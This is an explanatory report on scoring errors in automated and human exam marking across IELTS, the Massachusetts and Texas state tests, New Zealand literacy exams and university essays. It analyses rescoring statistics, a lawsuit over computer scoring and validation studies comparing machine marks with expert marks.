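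Candidates had little chance of finding the error themselves, because they had only a score that seemed too low and couldn't compare their answers with the key. *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test-takers in Vietnam* (Tieu Bac and Trong Nhan, 2025) describes a candidate who took the test in May 2024 and received 7.0 for Reading, well below what he expected. He doubted the score but thought that the scoring system could not be wrong. IELTS corrected it to 8.5 about 18 months later, long after the six-week period for requesting a re-mark had ended.

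Other candidates did pay for a re-mark of a test with a wrong result, and Cambridge English later refunded their fees. Ofqual doesn't say how many of these re-marks there were or what came of them. But IELTS already refunds the fee when a re-mark raises a section score, so the later refunds suggest that at least some re-marks left the score unchanged. Those candidates may have asked about a different section, or the re-mark may have relied on the same faulty marking. Other re-marks may have raised the score without anyone asking why the software had got it wrong. Cambridge English didn't discover the fault through any of these re-marks.

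Some candidates instead used One Skill Retake, which lets them sit a single section again. This was even less likely to reveal a scoring error, because a candidate who gets different questions and a higher score will probably attribute it to better preparation or a better day.

### Correcting the results

Cambridge English first planned to raise every score that was too low but to lower inflated scores only where leaving them would do more harm than good. Ofqual raised concerns because its default position is that an exam body should correct every wrong result. On 22 October 2025, after consulting immigration authorities, universities and bodies that license professionals, Cambridge English agreed to correct all the wrong scores.

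There are reasonable arguments for and against lowering inflated scores. A candidate with an inflated score had done nothing wrong and might already have enrolled on a course or started a job. But a licensing body needs to know whether someone has the English the work requires, and other applicants had to meet the requirement without help from a software fault. The decision also means that a candidate's score could fall without a request for a review, although an IELTS re-mark that the candidate requests can't lower the score.

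The emails to candidates went out in mid-November and early December, more than two months after the discovery. Candidates who sat the test in August 2023 waited over two years for a correction. Everyone with a wrong result, too high or too low, could choose a refund or a free resit, and Cambridge English also refunded earlier re-marks and One Skill Retakes. Candidates had until 1 May 2026 to claim. Refunds went to 26,246 people and 1,145 took a free resit, so at most 44% of those with wrong results got either.

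A refund does little for someone who has lost a university place. Many of the Vietnamese candidates told Tieu Bac and Trong Nhan that the correction made little practical difference, mostly because they had already applied with the old score. Cambridge English received 270 complaints and upheld 24. It accepted that 19 of the 270 concerned a missed opportunity, upheld two of those, and paid compensation.

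The documented effect on visas is small. Of the people with wrong results, 1,108 had taken the version of IELTS that the UK approves for visa applications, though some may not have used it for that purpose. Cambridge English asked immigration authorities in several countries and found four cases in which a wrong result had affected visa eligibility. All four later retook the test and met the requirement. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' use of the results, but warns that nobody can fully verify how much those organisations relied on them. Candidates who saw a low score and decided not to apply would not appear in any organisation's records.

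Cambridge English settled with Ofqual in June 2026 and agreed to pay £875,000, less than it would have paid in a contested case. That comes to about £14 for each person with a wrong result. Ofqual's *Notice of Costs Recovery in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) adds £10,000 for the regulator's costs. In response to the failure, Cambridge English also spent over £6 million on redress, a 24-hour support service and repairs to its systems.

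In a formal undertaking to Ofqual (2026), Cambridge English promises progress updates every two months and a final statement of compliance by 30 October 2027. Ofqual has agreed not to publish the action plan, so candidates and universities cannot check what has changed.

### Lessons for engines that learn

The IELTS software only compared answers with a key, so the case does not show how well a trained engine scores essays. But the marking rules were mostly sound. The worst damage came from the transfer of data between two programs, and every scoring engine depends on such transfers. A trained engine may still return a plausible mark if it receives an essay with half its text missing or the answer to a different question.

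Scoring errors would also be harder to repair with a trained engine. Once Cambridge English had the correct key, it could identify exactly which of nearly eight million tests had a wrong result. Essays have no such key, so to find the wrong marks, a provider has to run a corrected engine, if it knows what to correct, or pay people to read the essays again, and skilled readers will disagree about some of them.

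### Massachusetts essays in 2025

The Massachusetts failure did involve a trained engine. The state tests pupils every year in English, mathematics and other subjects through the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2019) describes the state education commissioner's investigation of automated essay scoring, which began in 2018 in the hope of getting results to schools and families sooner. The stakes for individual pupils are lower than with IELTS, and in early 2025 the state stopped using the high-school tests to decide who graduates.

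*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), describes how the state uses an automated engine to score essays. The engine learns from thousands of essays that people have marked. In grade 10, the engine and a person both score every essay. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores first and people read 10% of the essays as a check, so most essays get only the engine's score. An essay that the engine can't score goes to a person.

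In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6. The English test in grades 3 and 4 is worth 44 points, so a six-point error is about 14% of the total.

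DESE then had its contractor, Cognia, investigate. DESE said that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or roughly one in 540, had been scored wrongly, and that this averaged one or two students in each of 145 affected districts. These figures are inconsistent. The average is nearly ten essays per district, and no student writes more than two, so it must be at least about five students per district. DESE may have meant that one or two was typical, with a few districts having many more.

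### Why a teacher found it first

Unlike IELTS candidates, the teacher could read the answer next to its score. *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a set of training slides for schools from Massachusetts DESE, explains that the department releases about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8 before the official results. If this essay had been in the other half, the teacher would have seen only a zero, which could have meant that the pupil wrote almost nothing. The teacher presumably also knew how the pupil usually wrote.

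Parents could not have noticed the problem at that stage, because DESE told schools not to share the early results outside their organisations. The slides also list essays under "hand-scored items", although the engine gave the first score in every grade and the only score for most essays in grades 3 to 8. A teacher who believed the slides would have had no reason to suspect the software.

DESE credits its annual discrepancy period, when districts can report problems with preliminary results. The Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) puts that period at 6 to 11 August, about three weeks after the teacher raised the problem. The training slides list missing results, wrong student numbers and errors in a pupil's status, such as an absence for medical reasons, as discrepancies schools should look for, but they don't list disputed marks. The report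 from Lowell succeeded because a teacher and a district pursued it, and it might have failed in a district that reported only the listed discrepancies.

The human check on 10% of essays should have turned up some of the errors. If the errors occurred at random, about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays would have been in the sample. But the sample would have contained 75,000 of the 750,000 essays, so the faulty scores would have made up only about 0.2% of it. Human markers and engines differ by a point much more often than that, so a check on average agreement would hardly have revealed the problem. Investigating every large gap, such as a 0 from the engine and a 6 from a person, would work better.

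Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people read one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results. Reading more would help the pupils whose essays were in the larger sample, but it would do little to expose a rare fault unless someone followed up the individual discrepancies.

Cognia rescored the affected essays, and DESE says the problem was resolved in early August, about three weeks after the teacher noticed it. DESE also says the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches of essays was checked again. Families normally receive full score reports in the autumn, so these pupils' official results could be right the first time, a much better outcome for those affected than a refund two years later.

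The public explanation is less detailed than in the IELTS case. DESE attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue, which could mean that the engine misjudged the essays or that it never received them properly. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for school leaders, reports second-hand that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken off points without good reason, for example when pupils quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. This claim needs better evidence than a company newsletter, but if it is right, the engine had a lasting fault in how it judged writing, and rescoring the 1,400 essays may not have fixed it.

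The state held the discrepancy period again in 2026, from 5 to 10 August. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates*, a new online portal for families was due to open on 14 August, four days after the period ended.

### Errors from before AI scoring

Large scoring errors are much older than trained engines. *SAT Glitches Prompt Broader Testing Worries* (Honawar, 2006) reports that the College Board, which runs the SAT admission test, admitted scoring 4,000 students too low and 600 too high in October 2005. Together, these students made up just under 1% of the 495,000 who took the test, close to the share of IELTS tests with a wrong result. Pearson, which scanned the answer sheets, suggested that moisture had made the paper expand, and said the scanner had missed some faint marks.

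Those corrections came after about five months, while universities were still choosing students, and several changed their decisions. Rutgers University admitted seven more applicants and gave scholarships to two others. The IELTS corrections came too late for most candidates to benefit in this way.

The first recheck of the SAT sheets missed a batch of 1,600, which is a reason to be cautious about any provider's count of its own errors. IELTS told candidates that they were not affected if they had received no email, but those candidates have to trust that Cambridge English's search was complete.

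Honawar also describes scoring mistakes by ETS on a teacher-licensing test, reported in 2004. ETS gave 27,000 people wrong scores and told 4,100 of them they had failed when they had passed. It agreed to create an $11.1 million fund for damages, about $410 for each person with a wrong score. A person who wrongly fails a licensing exam may lose a job or a year's salary, and a refund of the test fee would cover little of that loss.

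### Errors that nobody finds

These cases are known because someone detected them, and some errors are easier to detect than others. In 2004, Connecticut noticed that the results for a whole test did not match an earlier pilot, and it had the written answers of some 120,000 students scored again (Archer, 2004). A fault that affects one essay in 540 leaves the overall results looking normal, and the problem in Massachusetts was discovered only because an essay that plainly deserved a higher score had received a zero.

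A trained engine could also take one point off every essay in a certain style without any single mark looking absurd. A teacher might disagree with the score but would probably accept it as a matter of judgement, and a candidate who never sees the marked essay would have no basis for disagreeing. Such an error could affect far more people than either of the recent failures without leading to an investigation. The 1.2% of IELTS tests and 0.2% of Massachusetts essays therefore can't be used to estimate how often automated scoring goes wrong.

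## What Texas rescoring figures show

A trained engine's less obvious errors are found only if someone has the answers marked again. Texas schools asked the state to do this 64,489 times in spring 2026, and enough of the results are public to work out how often a second marker gives a higher score. The figures show that many students received a score that another marker would raise. Some superintendents have taken the increases as evidence that the state's scoring engine marks too low, but the figures don't show that it marks worse than people do.

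### The test and its engine

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) is the state's school testing programme. Students take its reading test in grades 3 to 8 and in two high-school English courses, and more than 3.2 million took it in spring 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). Each test includes two short written answers worth three points in total and an essay worth ten points, six for ideas and four for language conventions such as grammar and spelling.

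A high-school student who fails the English test may have to take a remedial class, give up a sports period or follow a more complicated route to graduation, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The scores also affect schools' A-to-F ratings. If a school does badly for several years, the state's education commissioner can replace the district's elected board. The Austin Chronicle counted four state takeovers of districts between October 2025 and spring 2026.

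The Texas Education Agency (TEA) began using an automated scoring engine from the testing company Cambium Assessment in December 2023 because the state's test had changed. From 2023, Texas law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points. By 2024, students were writing about 15.8 million answers a year across all subjects, and the state had 21 days to mark them, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). TEA estimated that marking them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. One official told The Texas Tribune (2024) that TEA would need fewer than 2,000 temporary markers instead of about 6,000. TEA later gave the Chronicle a larger figure, a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000.

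The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the engine's first spring, explains how the hybrid scoring works. The engine scores every answer and then sends at least a quarter to people, who don't see its score. Whenever a person marks an answer, the human mark becomes the final one. An answer can reach a person in three ways:

- The system picks about 10% of answers at random, to check the engine and to retrain it on that spring's writing.
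- The engine flags an answer as odd, for example because it contains many words that were not in the training answers.
- The engine has low confidence in its own score, often because the answer falls on the border between two scores.

In spring 2024, people marked 28.2% of the 9.69 million reading answers, and the engine was the sole marker for the rest. It also gave some answers an automatic zero that no person checked. An essay got one if it had eight words or fewer, if at least 80% of it matched the passage or the instructions, or if it was mostly in Spanish. About 10% of essays received an automatic zero, and in grade 3 nearly 16% did. (Texas also offers a Spanish version of the test, which people mark in full.)

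### Requests and increases

Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a parent or school can ask for a rescore, but only the district's testing staff can file the request. A person then marks the answer again. The agency charges $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. A rescore can't lower the score, and neither can an IELTS re-mark.

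Rescoring requests on the reading test rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The 2024 total needs some caution because the Dallas district alone says it sent more than 4,600 answers that year. The two counts must cover different things. Dallas may have counted answers instead of tests, or included other subjects.

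By late July 2025, rescoring had raised nearly 6,200 scores, or 28% of that year's requests, and reviews were still under way. In 2026, it raised more than 13,300, which Menchaca describes as double the year before. This implies a final 2025 total of about 6,650 and a success rate of roughly 31% that year, compared with 21% in 2026.

The rate probably fell because schools had already sent their most promising cases. They made about 43,000 more requests in 2026 than in 2025 and got roughly 6,650 more score increases, so only about one in six of the extra requests succeeded. In 2026, TEA also began automatically rescoring essays for free when a student was one point short of the next performance level, which may have removed some strong cases from the paid requests. If the 13,300 includes any of these automatic reviews, the success rate for requests was below 21%.

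The Texas Education Agency stresses that rescoring raised the scores of only about 0.4% of everyone who took the reading test. But schools requested rescoring for only 2% of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the other 98% would have changed. The 0.4% is therefore the minimum share of scores that a second marker would raise, and it can't serve as an estimate of the error rate.

### The 27,200 students credited in September

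Texas announced a larger correction in September 2026, when about 27,200 students received extra credit on the reading test. These corrections are separate from the 13,300. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, explains that the state's content experts had reviewed "text entry" questions, which ask for a number, a word or a phrase. The requests from schools concerned longer answers. A student could have benefited from both, but each changed mark counts towards only one total.

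A TEA spokesperson said the scoring engine had marked none of the answers in the September review. The review therefore gives no evidence about how well the engine marks essays. The experts reviewed more than 1.6 million tests as part of an annual check, and scores rose on 1.7% of them. As a result, nine schools and five districts got better ratings. One Galveston middle school that had earned a D gained six points, rising to 75.

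The annual check helped twice as many students as all the requests did, and no family or school had to suspect an error or risk a fee. Such a check is much easier for short answers, because once the experts decide that a phrase deserves credit, they can apply the decision to everyone who wrote it.

### How a fair marker produces many increases

As with IELTS re-marks, some scores rise by chance when only increases count, and Texas schools also choose which tests to send. Together these can produce success rates of 21% or 31% even if the first marker was fair, so such rates don't prove that the first marks were too low.

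Suppose that two markers each give an essay the score it deserves 70% of the time, one point too few 15% of the time and one point too many 15% of the time. They would give the same score to 53.5% of essays. This is realistic for Texas, where the engine and the human markers agreed exactly on 49% to 61% of essay scores in 2024, depending on the grade and whether they were marking ideas or conventions.

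Now take 2,000 essays that the first marker gave a 4. If equal numbers of essays deserve a 3, a 4 and a 5, these 2,000 will include some that deserved less and some that deserved more:

| Deserved score | Essays given a 4 | Second mark higher | Second mark the same | Second mark lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 0 | 45 | 255 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 210 | 980 | 210 |
| 5 | 300 | 255 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 465 | 1,070 | 465 |

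The second marker gives a higher mark to 465 essays and a lower mark to another 465, so neither marker is harsher than the other. But Texas ignores the lower marks, so the public results would show that 23% of the scores went up and none went down.

Schools can do better than 23% because teachers know their students. Suppose they recognise and hold back the 300 essays that deserve a 3, along with half of the 1,400 that deserve a 4. Of the 1,000 they send, 360 come back with a higher score. This 36% is almost the same as the 35% that Dallas reported in 2025.

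Of those 360 students, 255 had received too low a mark the first time. The other 105 had the right mark and got a higher one by chance. So most of the successful requests were justified, even though the first marker was fair on average. TEA made a similar argument in a letter to the superintendent of Alpine, a small West Texas district, saying that districts usually send in only tests with a reasonable chance of a score change.

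The example shows only that the overall rates are compatible with a fair engine. Some results from 2025 are harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade requests succeeded, compared with 28% for all grades. Schools presumably chose third-grade tests in a similar way to the others, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

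The marking rules may partly explain the size of the increases. Two people mark each essay, and their marks are added together. An essay that gets zero for ideas must also get zero for conventions. If the first result is zero, and two later markers each give one point for ideas and one for conventions, the student gains four points. A small disagreement about whether the essay contains a developed idea can therefore cause a large jump. The engine could cause the same effect by wrongly treating an essay as copied and giving it an automatic zero. But neither rule explains why third grade stood out in 2025. It is reasonable to suspect a fault in how the engine marked that year's third-grade essay, and the human marks on a random tenth of those essays could confirm or rule this out.

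### Whether machine or human marks were worse

Of the 13,300 or so scores that rose in 2026, the engine had first marked 58% and people 42%. The figures can't show which did worse without a breakdown of the 64,489 requests by first marker. Three invented breakdowns give opposite answers:

| Share of requests first marked by the engine | Engine's marks that rose | Human marks that rose |
|---|---|---|
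| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

Engine marks rose more often than human marks if the engine first marked fewer than 58% of the tests that schools sent for rescoring, and less often if it marked more. In 2024, the engine was the only marker for about 72% of answers. If schools chose tests without regard to who had marked them, the last row is the closest to the truth and human marks rose almost twice as often as engine marks, which would weaken the claim that the engine is to blame.

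Even if rescoring raised people's scores more often than the engine's, that would not prove that people mark worse. People receive the answers that are hardest for the engine to score, including many on the border between two scores, and a second marker is more likely to disagree about those. A fair test would compare answers sent to people at random, excluding any the engine would have flagged anyway, with answers that only the engine marked. It would also need to count the scores that were lowered, since a marker who is often too generous would have few scores raised.

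The most useful test compares the machine and human scores for the random 10%, which TEA has whether or not anyone requested a rescore. In spring 2024, the engine's average scores for ideas and for conventions were within 0.15 of a point of the human averages in every grade. For ideas, the engine's average was slightly higher on seven of the eight tests. This is good evidence that the engine did not generally mark essays low that spring.

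The evidence is limited because Cambium, which makes the engine, did the analysis and left out answers that got automatic zeros or other special codes. The averages therefore can't show whether the engine gave those zeros correctly.

### The lawsuit and what a rescore proves

In August 2024, three days before the deadline for publishing that year's school ratings, five districts sued the education commissioner, Mike Morath. Another 28 joined on the morning of the hearing. Among other objections to the ratings, the Plaintiff School Districts' *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that Morath had introduced computer scoring without making sure that the scores remained valid and reliable. A trial judge blocked publication in September.

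The districts pointed to results they could not explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science and a large number of zeros on essays. Scores fell when automated scoring began, but other things had changed too. TEA's director of assessment noted that 2024's fifth-graders had been in first grade when the pandemic closed schools. Officials also said many of the students who got zeros in the first computer-scored tests were retaking an exam.

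The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's decision on 3 July 2025 and dismissed the case. Morath was immune from the suit unless the districts could show that he had exceeded his legal powers, and the court held that doubts about the engine required expert evidence. The state had supplied 160 pages of testimony from testing specialists and others, including Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests. The districts had called no testing expert. The ruling therefore reflects the evidence the districts brought, and with better preparation they could have challenged the engine more strongly.

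Chief Justice Scott Brister also wrote, of the rescoring figures, that written answers don't have precise scores, so a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is true of any single essay, but consistent differences in one direction across many rescores would point to a bias. This works only if the essays are chosen at random and the count includes lower marks too.

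Texas trains its scoring engine to predict human marks, and when both a person and the engine have marked an answer, it uses the person's mark. This rule determines the score, but it doesn't make every human mark accurate. In the random sample from 2024, two people marking the same essay gave exactly the same mark for ideas or conventions only about 60% to 74% of the time.

The districts have a better answer that accepts the court's point. Michelle Rinehart, Alpine's superintendent, agrees that marks for writing vary but objects that the rating system treats every score as exact. If nobody can say which of two marks is right, the state has little reason to be confident in a decision that depends on one of them. This argument is strongest for a student just below the pass mark, where the standard error of measurement already makes the result uncertain. It is weaker for the rating of a large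 school, because random errors mostly cancel over hundreds of students.

### Who files

More than 250 districts and charter school networks requested rescores in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's reporting. The state rated 1,208 districts in 2025 (Texas Education Agency, *TEA Releases 2025 A–F Accountability Ratings; 2024 Ratings Now Also Available*, 2025), so about one in five asked for rescores. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to press coverage and to superintendents talking to each other.

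Nearly 90% of the districts that filed had at least one score go up, which is unsurprising. The average district sent around 250 tests, and at a success rate of 21%, a district that sends only ten has about a 90% chance of at least one increase.

The districts that have reported their own results had quite different success rates:

| District and year | Sent for rescoring | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
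| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas, 2026 | More than 5,100 tests | 34% |
| Arlington, 2025 | 4,370 tests | 25% in grades 3 to 8, 16% in high school |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 tests | 37% |

Dallas and Arlington together account for up to 45% of the state's requests in 2025, so the statewide rate for that year depends heavily on which tests those two districts chose to submit. The Arlington percentages are from early August, before all the results were in.

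At the 2026 success rate, a district pays for about four failed requests for each one that succeeds, or nearly $200 per score increase. At Dallas's success rate, an increase costs about $100. If TEA charged for every failed request in 2026, districts owed it around $2.6 million. Arlington reportedly spent more than $200,000 in 2025. That is close to $50 for every test it sent, so it was probably the bill before any refunds.

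A district can justify the expense because a few points may change a school's rating. Dallas estimates that rescores, both automatic and requested, improved the ratings of five schools in 2026. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*, a guide from a regional service centre for schools, an increase counts towards the rating only if the district requests the rescore within a set period; after that, it changes only the student's own score. Even a district that files on time may have to wait for its ratings to change. The Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* reports that a problem at TEA kept Arlington's rescores out of the ratings published in August 2025. The Chronicle reports that 38 Arlington schools received higher scores that December, and some moved up a whole letter grade.

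The North East school district in San Antonio reviewed its scores in 2026 and concluded that requesting rescores would not help its results or ratings.

Families seldom request rescoring themselves. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, most students come from low-income homes, and the principal, Ben Jones, doubts that their parents would risk $50 on it. The district sent 59 of the school's tests for rescoring in 2025. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven students went from failing to passing. One of the seven could stay in a sports period with the basketball team. As with IELTS re-marks, students whose scores were also too low got no correction if nobody sent in their tests.

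A district's interests also differ from a student's. A district that requests rescores to improve its ratings has most reason to send tests that are close to the next performance level, and little reason to pay for a student whose score is badly wrong but would stay within the same level. The free automatic rescores help students who are one point short, whether or not their district is well informed, but they also miss students whose scores are badly wrong but would stay within the same level.

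### TELPAS and New Jersey

Texas also uses hybrid scoring on the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS) from grade 4 up. English learners take this test every year, and the results help decide when they stop receiving language support. The Texas Tribune reports that TELPAS scores have been low since a redesign introduced computer scoring. The questions and the scoring changed at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the low scores which change was responsible. Having people mark a random sample of the same answers would separate the effects of the two changes. The rescoring figures don't help with this, because they cover only the STAAR reading test.

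New Jersey chose Cambium for its own tests in 2026, under a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* describes a plan much like the Texas one. The engine would learn from practice tests and score most of the writing in grades 3 to 10 and on the high-school exit exam. Cambium expected people to mark about 25% of the answers.

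This would mean more human marking in New Jersey than before. In 2025, an engine was already the only marker for about 90% of essays on the state's tests. Around 2016, a person and an engine each marked every essay, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. The state moved away from that arrangement long before the new contract drew attention to computer scoring.

Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, would prefer people to do all the marking. Failing that, he wants a person to check the writing of every student who fails a computer-scored section. The case for this grew stronger after essays were wrongly scored in Massachusetts the year before. Families would not have to pay a fee or know about appeals, two obstacles that keep many in Texas from filing. Some students would pass on a lucky second mark, and nobody would recheck those who passed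 on a lucky first one. That may be acceptable for an exam that decides whether someone graduates, but the state could not use the number of overturned fails to judge the scoring engine. It would still need people to mark a random sample that included students who had passed.

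## How closely machine scores match expert markers

Schools chose which Texas tests to send for rescoring, so those results can't show how often an engine and an expert would agree on a typical answer. Validation studies compare the marks that experts and the engine give separately to the same answers. The engines' marks are very close to the experts' on short factual answers and much less close on university essays. But experts also disagree with each other more about essays, so each result needs a human baseline, the level of agreement between two experts on the same kind of work.

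### Short factual answers

Some of the best results come from medicine. Clauser and colleagues tested a scoring system built on a language model, using more than 35,000 answers to 71 short questions from a high-stakes test for medical students. The system gave the same mark as the human scorers 97% to 99% of the time, depending partly on how many marked answers it had learned from.

Human markers agree with each other at about the same rate. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) reports on 71 questions that appear to be the same ones. Four clinicians marked each answer right or wrong, and any two of them agreed 98% of the time.

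Such questions suit machines because an answer is at most 60 characters long, usually names something like a diagnosis or a treatment, and can only be right or wrong. It also helps that many candidates write exactly the same thing. When Mee and colleagues counted each distinct answer only once, agreement between clinicians fell to 95%.

The questions had also been screened for ambiguity. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) made them by removing the options from 100 multiple-choice questions, and three physicians then rejected 29 as too ambiguous to mark objectively. An exam body that kept such questions could expect lower agreement from both human and machine markers.

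In *ACTA*, Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023) describe an NBME system that compares each new answer with answers experts have already marked, finds the closest one in meaning and copies its mark. If no marked answer is close enough, a person marks the new one. In the test with the most training data, about 7% of answers went to people. Suen and colleagues also want experts to review candidates who score near or below the pass mark. Matching answers this way would help in a dispute, because the provider could show which earlier answer the system had matched, and an expert could judge whether the two mean the same thing.

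Even 98% agreement leaves room for disputes. If a test had 50 such questions and the engine had an independent 2% chance of marking each answer wrongly, about 64% of candidates would have at least one wrong mark, in their favour or against them. Most pass or fail results would not change, but some near the cut score would.

*ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) found that over 60% of ChatGPT's grades on postgraduate medical answers differed from human grades by more than a high-stakes exam could accept. Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, report that some general-purpose models did much better on high-school mathematics and English. Several were nearly perfect on many questions but weaker on others, and detailed rubrics improved their scoring.

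### Physics problems and a wrong answer key

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, models given the correct solution differed from the human reference mark by an average of 7% to 11% of the available marks, compared with 5% for individual human markers. The 5% figure slightly understates human error because the reference was usually a majority vote that included the marker's own mark.

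The models then marked the same answers with a deliberately wrong solution, and the average error rose to between 22% and 38%. With no solution at all, the error had been 9% to 18%. On five questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. A language model may therefore not protect against the kind of fault that affected IELTS, where the marking program received a scrambled key, because it may follow a wrong key even when it can recognise a correct answer.

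Older AI models wrote all the answers in this part of the study. Yeadon and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on how well the models would mark real students' work.

### A live writing exam in New Zealand

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) used its own trained engine to mark extended writing in the national literacy writing test in May 2026, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. Human marking served as a check, especially near the pass boundary.

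*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared the engine's scores on 32,406 answers with marks from people who could not see those scores. Each answer gets 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria. The engine and the human gave the same score on a criterion 79.6% of the time and were almost never more than a point apart. Total scores, out of 16, matched exactly only 40% of the time, and about one in six differed by two points or more. The engine agreed least with people on grammar, punctuation and spelling.

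Quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.76 for the separate criteria. The earlier *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) puts the usual figure for two human markers at about 0.6. The engine may therefore agree with a human marker at least as well as a second human would. But the 0.6 comes from other essays, and kappa tends to be higher when answers vary more in quality.

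The sample also makes the comparison difficult. It was weighted toward answers the engine scored with low confidence, answers near the cut scores, and some with a score of 1 or 4. The low-confidence answers probably lowered agreement, while the very weak and very strong ones may have raised kappa. A second human marking of the same answers would give a much better baseline.

### University essays

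The largest recent test on university essays produced weaker results. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, used 761 psychology essays that 125 students submitted for their degrees at three universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100. The table compares the three models' combined marks with the official ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks put the essays in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

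| University | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The researchers suspect that the range of grades explains much of the difference between universities, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026). Cambridge had the narrowest range, and when most essays are middling, a middling mark is often in the right class. But a narrow range normally makes essays harder to rank, and the models also ranked essays best at Cambridge. Something else must have helped there, perhaps the exam conditions, since all the Cambridge essays were written in exam halls and all the Manchester ones were coursework.

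OpRaise had only one official mark for each essay, so it could not measure how much human markers would have disagreed about them. It compared the kappas with the usual level of agreement between human markers, and only Cambridge's kappa came close.

OpRaise gave the models considerable help by trying 27 prompts with each, some of which included the full rubric, the expected distribution of marks and an instruction to avoid bunching them. It chose the best prompt for each model using 153 of the 761 essays and then included those essays in the final results, which may make the results slightly too favourable. OpRaise also warns that its figures apply only to the models it tested.

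The models tended to give slightly higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences. Vocabulary had the strongest link. The human marks barely showed this pattern, although they should have if better students simply wrote in a richer style. This is good evidence that the models gave credit for qualities that the examiners largely ignored. Editing only the style of an essay and marking it again would be a stronger test.

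### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models gave too many middling marks. On average, essays that examiners had marked at 75 received several marks fewer from the models, and essays marked at 50 received several more. A second human marker would produce some of the same effect, because essays with very high marks were, on average, a little lucky with their first marker. But the second marker's scores should be about as spread out as the first's, so luck can't explain why the models' marks had only 47% to 82% of the human spread.

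Smith, Shore and Francis found that when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, they gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did and strong essays lower marks. In one case, the human and machine marks differed by 40 out of 100, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*.

New Zealand's trained engine had a milder version of the problem in 2025. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for human marks. This is partly because the engine gives decimals and people give whole numbers, but Dong and colleagues also found that the engine gave a 3 to some work that human markers had given a 4.

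Engines trained to keep their average error small are likely to favour middling marks. When an engine has little evidence of an essay's quality, a mark near the average is the safest prediction because it is unlikely to be very wrong.

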